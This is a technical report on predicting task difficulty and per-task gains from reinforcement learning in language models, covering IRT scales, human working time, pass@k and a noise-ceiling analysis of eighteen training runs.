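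The method can't predict anything for a wholly new model. A checkpoint fresh from training counts as new, so the developer would have to run it on some tasks first. A new pairing of known parts needs fewer runs. In a test with 30 held-out pairs, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average before the agent had tried any tasks. Testing on randomly chosen tasks took about ten tasks to match that accuracy, and the method's advantage over random testing was gone by about 40 tasks.

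Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may no longer simply add as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. Reinforcement learning inside a single scaffold could cause this if part of what the model learns works only with that scaffold's tools.

### Anchoring difficulty to human working time

Human working time is another possible guide to difficulty, and people can sometimes estimate it before any AI has tried a task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined how closely the two are related. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to pooled results from five sources, with 51% of the cells filled. One source was a set of 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capability by the length of tasks a model can complete. These tasks came with human completion times, so Liu and colleagues could fit a line:

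log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variance in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a ten-minute task should therefore take a person about 51 minutes.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate how long tasks without exact labels would take humans. For most SWE-bench Verified tasks, the estimates were between a minute and an hour. For MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, they treated submitting a valid entry and winning a medal as separate tasks. Their estimates were mostly between 4 and 64 hours for medals and much lower for valid entries.

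BRIDGE's estimates were checked on Cybench, a set of security challenges with records of how long the first human solver took. For 92.3% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and double the recorded time, but the R² was only 0.45. The R² could be this low if most of the tasks took similar amounts of time, or if the few misses were large. Estimates from raw success rates were much too low. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, given only the task descriptions, got the rough order right but gave times that were too long. On SWE-bench Verified, where human annotators had sorted tasks into four time ranges, BRIDGE also matched the labels better than these alternatives.

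All of this requires models to have tried the tasks already. Liu and colleagues even dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. To forecast an untried task, the developer would have to use the line in reverse, estimating difficulty from human time. The strong fit on METR's tasks makes this a reasonable first guess, but the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench are for predicting human time from difficulty.

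The reverse method also requires the time a human would take on each new task, and the language models guessed these times poorly. Even a correct time gives only the task's difficulty, not its discrimination. In the BRIDGE fit, discrimination is 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would succeed 98% of the time at METR's value and 75% at GDPval's.

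### Predicting from the wording alone

Exam designers have long wanted to know how hard a question is before any student sees it, since trial runs cost money and can leak questions. Expert ratings are a poor substitute for trial runs, because they agree only weakly with difficulties fitted to students' answers, according to the review of earlier work in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025).

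Language models do not estimate difficulty very well when asked directly. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, and compared the ratings with official difficulties from item response theory (IRT). With each model's best prompt, the highest rank correlation was 0.37. On average, every model underestimated the difficulty. OpenAI's o3 was off by about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, possibly because questions that are hard for students can be trivial for a strong model.

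Always guessing the average difficulty gave a typical error of 1.19 points, and no model did better. The closest model, at 1.40, had a rank correlation of only 0.10, so its ratings barely distinguished harder questions from easier ones. Brant and colleagues could reduce the errors by adding a constant to each model's ratings, but this would not change the order in which the model ranked the questions.

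Training a model specifically to estimate difficulty may work better. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained small text models to predict the difficulty of English reading questions. The rank correlation on unseen questions was about 0.54 for the simplest version with 800 training questions, and 0.65 for the best version with 23,000.

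However, only 787 questions had difficulties based on student data, so a commercial language model labeled the rest. On those 787, the model's labels had a correlation of just 0.48 with the student-based difficulties. Netík and Martinková point out that even perfect predictions of the labels would be no closer to the real difficulties than this. If the prediction errors are unrelated to the label errors, predictions with a correlation of 0.65 with the labels would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with difficulty for students. They also cite a 2024 competition on medical exam questions in which the best entry's error was only about 4% lower than that of guessing the same difficulty for every question.

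Descriptions of whole benchmarks are more informative. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 results from published papers, along with descriptions of the task and experimental set-up. They removed dataset names and scores from the descriptions and asked language models to forecast each result on a scale from 0 to 100. On results published in 2025, after the forecasting models' training data ended, GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.6 points. Always guessing the average gave an error of 23.0 points, and regressions on text embeddings did only slightly better.

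When Park and colleagues kept only GPT-5's most confident forecasts, the error fell to as little as 9.9, though this left fewer forecasts. Seven researchers and students who made 140 forecasts from the same descriptions had an error of 19.6, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. With web search, its error was 14.0, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its accuracy.

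These forecasts could help the developer choose between benchmarks, but not between tasks within one. A benchmark with an average score of 50% might consist of tasks that the model solves half the time, or of tasks that it always solves mixed with tasks that it never solves. Reinforcement learning gets plenty of training signal from the first kind of benchmark and none from the second. Also, nearly all of the 2025 results were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had already been written about extensively, unlike a model halfway through a private training run.

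The exam studies' methods work quite well for AI models. Ge and colleagues also regress fitted difficulties on features of the text. However, a task's difficulty for people doesn't carry over to models. The ratings in the ENEM study suggest that what students find hard can look easy to a model. The close fit in BRIDGE comes from tasks that range from single steps to long research projects, so it doesn't guarantee agreement among tasks of similar length.

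Programming tasks also differ from exam questions in where their difficulty lies. Much of it can be in the repository and the tests, while an exam question contains nearly everything the student has to work with. Students are also much the same from year to year, but a model released next year may differ a lot from every model in the table.

### Estimates that change during training

A developer who has already started a training run can also estimate a task's difficulty from the model's results on other tasks so far. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to choose training tasks. Trainers prefer tasks with a pass rate near 50%, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Dynamic sampling, a common method, finds such tasks by having the model attempt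 more tasks than needed and discarding the uninformative ones, which wastes many rollouts.

Qu and colleagues replace the extra attempts with a small predictor called GPS. Before each training step, GPS predicts the model's current pass rate on every task in the pool from an embedding of the task and a summary of the rewards so far. It then picks a batch of tasks with predicted rates near 50%, favouring tasks that differ from each other and from the previous batch. The model attempts them, and the results are used to update both the model and the predictor. GPS can use results from related tasks to make predictions for tasks the model has not yet attempted, for which some earlier predictors had no data because they kept a separate record for each task.

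The predictions became useful within a few steps and their rank correlation with actual success rates kept rising. Qu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics and compared GPS with random choice and dynamic sampling:

| | Random choice | Dynamic sampling | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model: average accuracy | 54.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Training time | 16 hours | 30 hours | 16 hours |
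| 7-billion-parameter model: average accuracy | 65.5% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 77 hours | 49 hours |

GPS roughly matched dynamic sampling in much less time and used up to 69% fewer rollouts across the experiments. The larger model took longer with GPS than with random choice because it wrote longer answers. After training, the predictor still ranked tasks usefully on most unseen benchmarks, but the correlation weakened on subjects far from the training data.

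This estimate is updated during training rather than made in advance. Before the first step there are no rewards to learn from, and each later prediction is about the model at that step. The rule for choosing tasks doesn't forecast gain either. It scores each task by −(p − 0.5)², where p is the predicted pass rate, so task A at 80% and task B at 20% get the same priority, −0.09, even though the developer wanted to know which would improve more.

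### Problems beyond the solved range

None of these methods yet helps much with task C, the broken compiler that every model has failed to repair. One proposal for such problems is to record several features of every task instead of looking for a single measure of difficulty. These might include an expert's working time, the price someone would pay for a solution, and how much help a person had to give an AI system that worked on the task. Researchers would check which features predict difficulty among solved tasks, study the tasks with the largest prediction errors, and add features that might explain those errors. They could then apply the resulting formula to unsolved tasks.

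There are good reasons to use more than one feature. The prices that clients paid for freelance jobs in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark were a poor guide to difficulty. Working time is a better guide, but a two-hour task with a clear goal may be much easier for a model than one with a vague goal. Working time is also getting harder to measure, since few programmers want to spend days on a task without AI help. The combined cost of human and AI labour avoids that problem, though the AI part changes as prices fall and models improve.

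The main problem is that features can predict difficulty among solved tasks but fail to predict it among harder ones. The two-rating formula from earlier shows one way this happens. If task C gets the highest rating of 5 on both features, its predicted difficulty is 3.5, the formula's maximum. But the three models' 600 failures make even a difficulty of 4 implausible, so the true difficulty is almost certainly above that maximum. Any linear formula that uses only ratings with a fixed maximum has such a limit, including Ge and colleagues' formula when it uses ratings alone.

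Adding features with no maximum, such as working time, removes the ceiling, but Task C may be unsolved because of something that hardly varies among the solved tasks. For example, the compiler's output may not indicate whether a partial repair is on the right track. If every solved task gives clear feedback, a regression on those tasks can't estimate how much harder a task is without it. Some features are also missing for unsolved tasks, since nobody can time an expert on a problem that no expert has solved.

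Hiding tasks at random, as in the main test by Ge and colleagues, can't reveal this failure, because the hidden tasks are about as hard as the rest. A better test would fit the features on the easier half of a benchmark and use them to rank the tasks in the harder half by difficulty. Better still, researchers could take the tasks that no model had solved by a certain date and predict which ones later models would solve first. Until a method passes a test like that, the developer should treat a predicted difficulty for task C as a guess.

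The methods differ in what they need and in what they actually predict:

| Method | Needs | Predicts | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task files (Ge and colleagues) | Agents' results on other tasks; the new task's statement, repository and tests, and ideally its solution | Difficulty of a new task for AI agents | Hidden tasks in four benchmarks; two whole unseen benchmarks; new pairings of known models and scaffolds |
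| Human-time anchor (Liu and colleagues) | Models' results on the new tasks; human times for some other tasks | Human working time | SWE-bench Verified time ranges; Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved |
| Direct ratings of exam questions (Brant and colleagues) | The question's wording | Difficulty for students | 1,031 Brazilian exam questions |
| Trained text models (Netík and Martinková) | The question's wording; hundreds or thousands of labelled questions | Difficulty for students | 4,459 unseen reading questions, with labels from a language model |
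| Written descriptions (Park and colleagues) | A description of the benchmark and set-up | A model's average score | 2,290 published results; 79 results from newly released papers |
| Predictor inside training (Qu and colleagues) | Rewards from the run so far | The model's current pass rate | Training runs on mathematics and number puzzles; unseen benchmarks |
| Feature portfolio | Several measured features per task; difficulties of solved tasks | Difficulty of unsolved tasks | Apparently no unsolved tasks yet |

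## Turning difficulty into an expected gain

A difficulty scale gives the pass rate of a model whose ability is known. A gain is the difference between two pass rates, so the developer also has to assume something about what training does to ability. The simplest assumption is that a run raises the model's ability θ by some amount Δ and leaves every task's difficulty b unchanged. With s for the logistic function of the Rasch model, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), this gives

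gain = s(θ + Δ − b) − s(θ − b)

For a model with an ability of 0 and a run that adds one logit, the forecasts are:

| Difficulty | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Easy tasks have little room to improve, and on very hard ones the model still fails nearly every time after its ability rises by one logit. The gain is largest where the logistic curve is equally steep at θ − b and θ + Δ − b. The curve's slope is symmetric around zero, so these two values must be equal and opposite. The task that improves most therefore has difficulty b = θ + Δ/2, halfway between the old ability and the new one.

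The developer can use the formula to answer their first question. One extra logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Task A, the date-parsing bug, goes from 80% to 92%, and task B, the slow sorting routine, goes from 20% to 40%, so B should improve more. Task C, the broken compiler, gains 0.4 percentage points if its difficulty is 6 and almost nothing if it is 10.

The ranking of tasks by expected gain can change with the size of the run. With Δ = 1, a task of difficulty 0 gains more than a task of difficulty 2 (23 points against 15). With Δ = 4, it gains less (48 points against 76). The developer therefore needs a rough estimate of Δ to rank the tasks. The table of past results doesn't contain that estimate, so it has to come from earlier training runs or a short pilot.

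The expected gain also depends on a task's discrimination. In the two-parameter model, one extra logit of ability can raise the success rate by up to 46 percentage points on a task with a discrimination of 2, but by at most 12 on a task with a discrimination of 0.5.

The forecast's weak point is its assumption that training raises one general ability by the same amount for every task. The two AIME problems described earlier violate this assumption because they moved in opposite directions. Δ may also vary when every task improves. In the made-up forecast at the start of this report, task B actually rose from 20% to 30%, which implies a Δ of 0.54, and task A rose from 80% to 84%, which implies 0.27. After a run, a developer can calculate Δ for every task. If the values differ by more than sampling noise, a single Δ does not describe the run's effect.

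### Which tasks produce a learning signal

The gain formula concerns the tasks on which the developer measures the model. A separate calculation shows which tasks are useful to train on. As explained earlier, the model learns from a GRPO group only if the results are mixed. With G independent rollouts and a pass rate of p, all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

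probability of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts per group, this works out as follows:

| Pass rate | Probability of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 |

This is why the common advice is to train on tasks of medium difficulty. At a pass rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups are wasted.

The advice is about efficiency, and there are several ways around it. One is to repeat tasks. A run that visits a task 20 times with eight rollouts each has an 80% chance of at least one success if the pass rate is 1%, but only a 15% chance if it is 0.1%. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. A single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.6, compared with +1.0 for each success when half the group succeeds.

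Transfer between tasks can break the rule. Suppose training on easier tasks adds three logits of general ability. A task that started with a 0.1% success rate is now at about 2%, and its chance of a mixed group has risen from 0.8% to 15%, even though the model never succeeded on that task during training. A hard training task with few mixed groups may also be worth more than one with many, if what the model learns from a rare success helps on thousands of other tasks.

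### The edge of competence

The cleanest test of the rule uses artificial problems whose difficulty the researchers set. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained copies of it with GRPO, each on 200,000 problems from a different range: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if its steps were also right.

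On problems of 2–10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. On harder problems, training on the 11–14 range raised pass@128 every time, including on problems of 15–20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the 11–14 range the model's edge of competence, meaning that the problems go beyond what the model saw in pre-training but it still solves some of them given 128 attempts. They recommend choosing tasks that a model fails on a single attempt but solves within k attempts.

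This recommendation includes tasks much harder than those of middling difficulty. A task with a 1% pass rate qualifies because it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, although 92% of its groups of eight would contain no successes and so provide no learning signal. Both rules exclude tasks the model always solves, but they differ in how low a pass rate they accept.

A second experiment in the same work is less encouraging for difficulty scales. The researchers varied how often pre-training included very simple problems set in a second, rarer context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second context. At 1%, the skills carried over even to problems of 20 operations. The gain therefore depended on what the model had seen in pre-training, which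 a developer who knows only which hard problems the model fails would probably miss.

The model had only 100 million parameters, and the problems were all of one artificial kind. The researchers could also use the operation count to measure difficulty reliably beyond the solved range, but a developer working with real tasks has no such measure.

### Facts the model almost never recalls

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the middling-difficulty rule. They used reinforcement learning to improve factual recall in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had to answer trivia questions without reasoning first. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms on test questions that did not rely on any fact from the training set, so the models had not simply memorised the answers during the run.

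Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. After training, they counted how many test questions the model got right that the base model had got wrong under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

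The last column shows greedy accuracy after training, which rises with the starting pass rate, as expected. If greedy accuracy roughly matches the pass rate, questions that started at about 10% gained about 40 points, while those that started above 50% gained at most 33. This fits the hump shape of the logistic formula.

The rule failed when choosing training questions. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of easy, medium and very hard questions and compared their gains with the gain from the full training set. Training on the easy set, where each question had at least 65 correct samples, produced 31% of the full gain. The medium set, with 3 to 64 correct samples per question, produced 70%. The very hard set, whose questions the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples, produced 83%.

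A question can have a pass rate above zero even if the model fails it in all 128 samples. With a true pass rate of 0.5%, this happens 53% of the time. Rewards on questions with no successes in 128 samples started near zero and climbed steadily, because the model occasionally produced a correct answer and training reinforced it. What the model learned then helped it recall other facts.

I would not assume this result holds for programming tasks without testing it, since a model can easily guess a short answer by luck but not a compiler repair. Even within trivia, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started at 4–5% accuracy. Very hard questions seem to help when they are part of a set the model already does reasonably well on.

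### Forecasting whole runs from pass@k

A developer may also want to choose between several versions of a model before running reinforcement learning. Many developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and then continue with the version that has the best pass@1. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can select the wrong version. In one case, a model fine-tuned for eight passes over the data scored better than one fine-tuned for two, but was worse after reinforcement learning.

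They tested two other predictors, pass@64 and generalisation loss. Generalisation loss measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts worked solutions it hasn't seen, and it rises when fine-tuning goes on too long. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor's forecasts and mathematics scores after reinforcement learning.

| What varied between versions | Model | Pass@1 | Generalisation loss | Pass@64 |
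|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of fine-tuning examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of fine-tuning examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 did better every time. This is probably because pass@1, like the benchmark averages discussed earlier, is the same for a model that always solves the same half of the problems and one that solves every problem half the time. Pass@64 is 50% for the first model and almost 100% for the second. Generalisation loss has gaps because it isn't comparable between versions that learned from different kinds of examples.

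These are still forecasts of the final level among versions of one base model. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, every version ended up with nearly the same score, so there was little to predict. Kang and colleagues also reported the best result from at least four training runs per version, so a developer who does only one run should expect more noise.

Pass@k before training predicts a model's gain less well than it predicts performance after training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared models of 1 and 4 billion parameters trained on the same text. The larger model started and finished higher on competition mathematics, but it did not improve by more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training produced a substantially larger gain.

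Pass@k also doesn't help much in choosing between individual tasks. For a single task, it rises whenever the pass rate rises, so pass@64 and pass@1 rank tasks in the same order. Its advantage comes from averaging over many tasks. The extra attempts do give a better estimate of the pass rate on tasks the model rarely solves.

### Can training reach beyond the base model?

The expected gain on task C depends on whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that base models overtake their trained versions once both get hundreds of attempts, and that the base models could already solve nearly everything the trained ones solved. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), however, reported that much longer training does enlarge the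 set of problems a model can solve.

If Yue and colleagues are right, forecasting gets easier, because the developer can give the base model several hundred attempts at each task and forecast no gain on tasks where every attempt fails. If *ProRL* is right, the model will improve on some of those tasks, and predicting which ones requires difficulty estimates for tasks harder than those the base model can solve, where the difficulty scale is least reliable.

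The most detailed evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues' view of the size of the effect. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. All of them reason at length before answering, and an attempt that hits the length limit counts as a failure. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into finishing, reliability and reach.

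The finishing gain comes from answering more often before the limit, and the reliability gain comes from getting more of the finished attempts right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a pass rate of 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, for a pass rate of 44%. Finishing contributes (0.80 − 0.60) × 0.55 = 11 points, and reliability contributes 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 3 points.

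Reach covers problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. It adds up the trained model's pass rates on those problems, subtracts the base model's pass rates on problems where the trained model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and divides by the total number of problems. The subtraction is needed because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. When Yang gave most of the models 24 more attempts, the trained models solved 23% of the problems their base models had failed eight times, and the base models solved 27% of the problems the trained models had failed eight times.

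With tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts within the limit used in training. In those comparisons, reliability added an average of 3.2 points and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling them or reading the solutions. Five were confirmed as physics problems the trained model had newly learned to solve. The others were mostly problems that the base model solved when given more attempts.

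A proponent of *ProRL* could fairly object to the strict definition of reach. A problem doesn't count towards reach if the base model got seven attempts wrong and ran out of tokens on the eighth, even if the trained model always solves it. Counting such problems would lift reach above 2 points for only one model, ProRL v2, at 6.7 points. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five real physics wins, so very long training may have a different effect. The base models had also already learned from stronger models' reasoning, which may have left less to discover.

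A forecast of the average pass@1 gain on problems like these would miss only about two points if it ignored reach. A developer can measure the finishing part before training by giving the untrained model a higher token limit. On problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68%, while the base models scored 44% under that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. A developer whose table mixes results from different limits should account for the limits before fitting anything, because otherwise a long task will look like a hard one.

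### Gains and losses behind an unchanged total

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's overall pass@256 could fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts probably already has a pass@256 of nearly 100%. Further training on it can't raise that figure much, but can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

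They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems that it had been able to solve became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

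Some of the newly solved problems may have been solved by luck. Even without training, a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.1% has a 23% chance of at least one success in a fresh batch of 256 attempts. An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a real gain. When they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

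Those problems would have had no effect in ordinary GRPO, but Chen and colleagues used a loss that penalises every failed attempt, so the model still learned what to avoid. The mixed-group formula therefore applies only to one family of algorithms. Which tasks are worth training on also depends on the goal, since their method for concentrating on unsolved problems gave a lower pass@1 than GRPO on all four benchmarks they tested.

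Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1, from 10.3% to 19.8%, but barely changed its pass@256, which went from 61.6% to 61.4%. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution but uses the trained model's top choice of next token wherever the two models' top choices differ, at about 4% of positions. The hybrid's pass@1 was 19.0%, almost matching the trained model's, and its pass@256 was 67.5%, higher than either model's.

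The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Its lead over the base model has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points, which includes zero, so the result doesn't prove that training taught the model to solve new problems. It does suggest that pass@256 after training understates how useful the learned choices are, because training also made the model's outputs less varied.

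The order of training stages affects this loss. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

The developer's forecast therefore needs to state both the number of attempts and the training recipe. Pass@256 can show no gain even when pass@1 rises a lot, or when many individual problems improve while others get worse. For task C, repeated failures by the base model are good evidence that an ordinary run won't help, but a very long run, or one that learns from failed groups, could still succeed.

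### Does training at one difficulty help at another?

The logistic formula assumes that a model that gains one logit on easy tasks also gains one logit on hard tasks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested a similar assumption using an IRT scale. They fitted Rasch difficulties to public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty. Then they trained seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

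Training helped most on the difficulty bins next to the one it used, and helped less on bins further away. On distant bins, the models sometimes did worse than with no training. For example, training on the hardest questions in BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, lowered accuracy on easy ones. The effect varied by dataset and model family. Training on one bin of ARC, a set of school science questions, hardly changed accuracy on the other bins. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the Qwen models improved across a moderate range of difficulties, while the Llama models mostly did not.

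Some of this may come from small training sets. A bin of ARC has only 117 questions, and five passes over so few examples could easily teach a model little or make it worse. But if the pattern holds for reinforcement learning, a single Δ is too high for tasks far from the training data's difficulty and too low for tasks close to it.

Across most of the benchmarks, Kordi and colleagues found almost no correlation between IRT difficulty and human measures such as school grade, expert ratings or the thinking skills a question requires. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable across benchmarks, since the correlation with difficulty was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in the professional exam questions of MMLU-Pro. The IRT difficulty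 ranking also held for newer models. The accuracy of Qwen3 models, which were not included in the fit, fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

This could explain part of the disagreement about which tasks to train on. A "hard" set chosen by school grade may contain many questions that are easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues cite two earlier reinforcement learning studies with opposite results. Sun and colleagues (2024) used human labels and found that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks. Pikus and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty with a language model and found that the hardest examples worked best.

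Direct evidence on how far gains from reinforcement learning spread is mixed. In the trivia experiments, training on the hardest questions improved recall of unrelated facts, and in the arithmetic experiments, training on problems with 11–14 operations improved performance on problems with up to 20. Yang found much less transfer in a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised the pass rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but did not raise it on 293 other hard problems or on a held-out set.

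A forecaster can allow for this by estimating Δ separately for tasks in the training set, similar tasks outside it, and tasks of a different kind or difficulty. This requires results for each task from before and after at least one completed run. Without them, the logistic formula is a reasonable first guess for tasks that resemble the training data, but I would put little weight on it for other tasks.

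## Checking predicted gains against real training runs, problem by problem

A developer can check the logistic formula's forecasts only against real training runs, using each problem's pass rate before and after training. If the forecasts are wrong for a single run, the developer can't tell whether the formula is at fault or the gains depended on the random seed and sampling luck, which no forecast could have anticipated. Comparing several runs from the same base model can separate these explanations, because gains due to chance differ from run to run. Duan made this comparison in October 2026 with eighteen runs.

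### Eighteen runs on two small models

Both base models have 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ("R1-Distill" below) had already learned to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ("Qwen-Math") was pretrained specially for mathematics.

Eight runs started from R1-Distill. Six are public reinforcement learning checkpoints from six groups. Duan trained the other two by distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns to match another trained model's word choices on them. Ten runs started from Qwen-Math, all of them public checkpoints from eight groups. These vary widely, and include one that used a single training problem and another that used spurious rewards.

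The test problems came from mathematics competitions. Duan removed every problem that matched one in any of several public training sets, which left 1,264. Adding 268 problems from competitions held in 2025 and 2026 brought the total to 1,532. The base models attempted most problems 256 times, and the trained models attempted every problem 64 times.

The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts, or at most about 10%. Duan also left out problems on which more than a quarter of Qwen-Math's attempts had no final answer, because training easily fixes that failure. This left 156 problems for R1-Distill and 249 for Qwen-Math. The results don't cover tasks like C, the broken compiler, which the base model never solved.

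### The noise ceiling

Duan first asked how well any forecast could do. The calculation for R1-Distill goes as follows.

1. Split the eight runs into two groups of four. Average each problem's gain within each group, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists of averages. Repeat this for every possible split and take the mean, r. Working back from the published ceiling, r was about 0.82.
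2. Correct for the size of the groups. An average over eight runs is less noisy than an average over four, so r is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full average: R = 2r / (1 + r) = 0.90.
3. Take the square root. The noise ceiling is √0.90 = 0.95.

The square root follows from a simple model in which each problem's average gain is the sum of a part that tends to repeat across runs and a remainder that no one could forecast. Reliability, R, is the repeating part's share of the total variance. A perfect forecaster would predict the repeating part exactly, and those predictions would have a correlation of √R with the average gains.

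The ceiling helps interpret other correlations. Duan's best signal for R1-Distill had a correlation of 0.52 with the average gain. Squaring this gives 0.27, and dividing by the reliability of 0.90 gives 0.30, so the signal explained 30% of the explainable variance. If the ceiling had been 0.55, the signal would have explained almost 90%, and there would be little reason to look for a better one.

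For runs from unrelated groups, the ceilings were 0.89 on R1-Distill and 0.90 on Qwen-Math. On the newest competition problems, which are more recent than R1-Distill's training runs, they were 0.89 for both models. These figures are somewhat too high because all the gains are measured against the same estimate of the base pass rate. If the base model was lucky on a problem, all the runs appear to have gained less on it, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. With separate base attempts for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

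A single run is still hard to forecast, even though the ceiling for the average is high. Only 28% of the variance in one R1-Distill run's gains was shared with other runs, and only 36% for Qwen-Math. Sampling noise made up another 5% and 7%, respectively, and the rest was specific to the run. Even a perfect forecast of the shared part would correlate at only about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with the gains from one Qwen-Math run.

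### Signals available before training

Several of Duan's signals measure the probability the base model assigns to a correct solution. A larger related model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote the solutions, and Duan computed the base model's probability for each token. The table shows each signal's rank correlation with the average gain, across the 127 and 191 rarely solved problems for which the larger model found a solution.

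| Signal | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average probability per token | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Tokens outside the base model's top 16 choices | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Length of the solution | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
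| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

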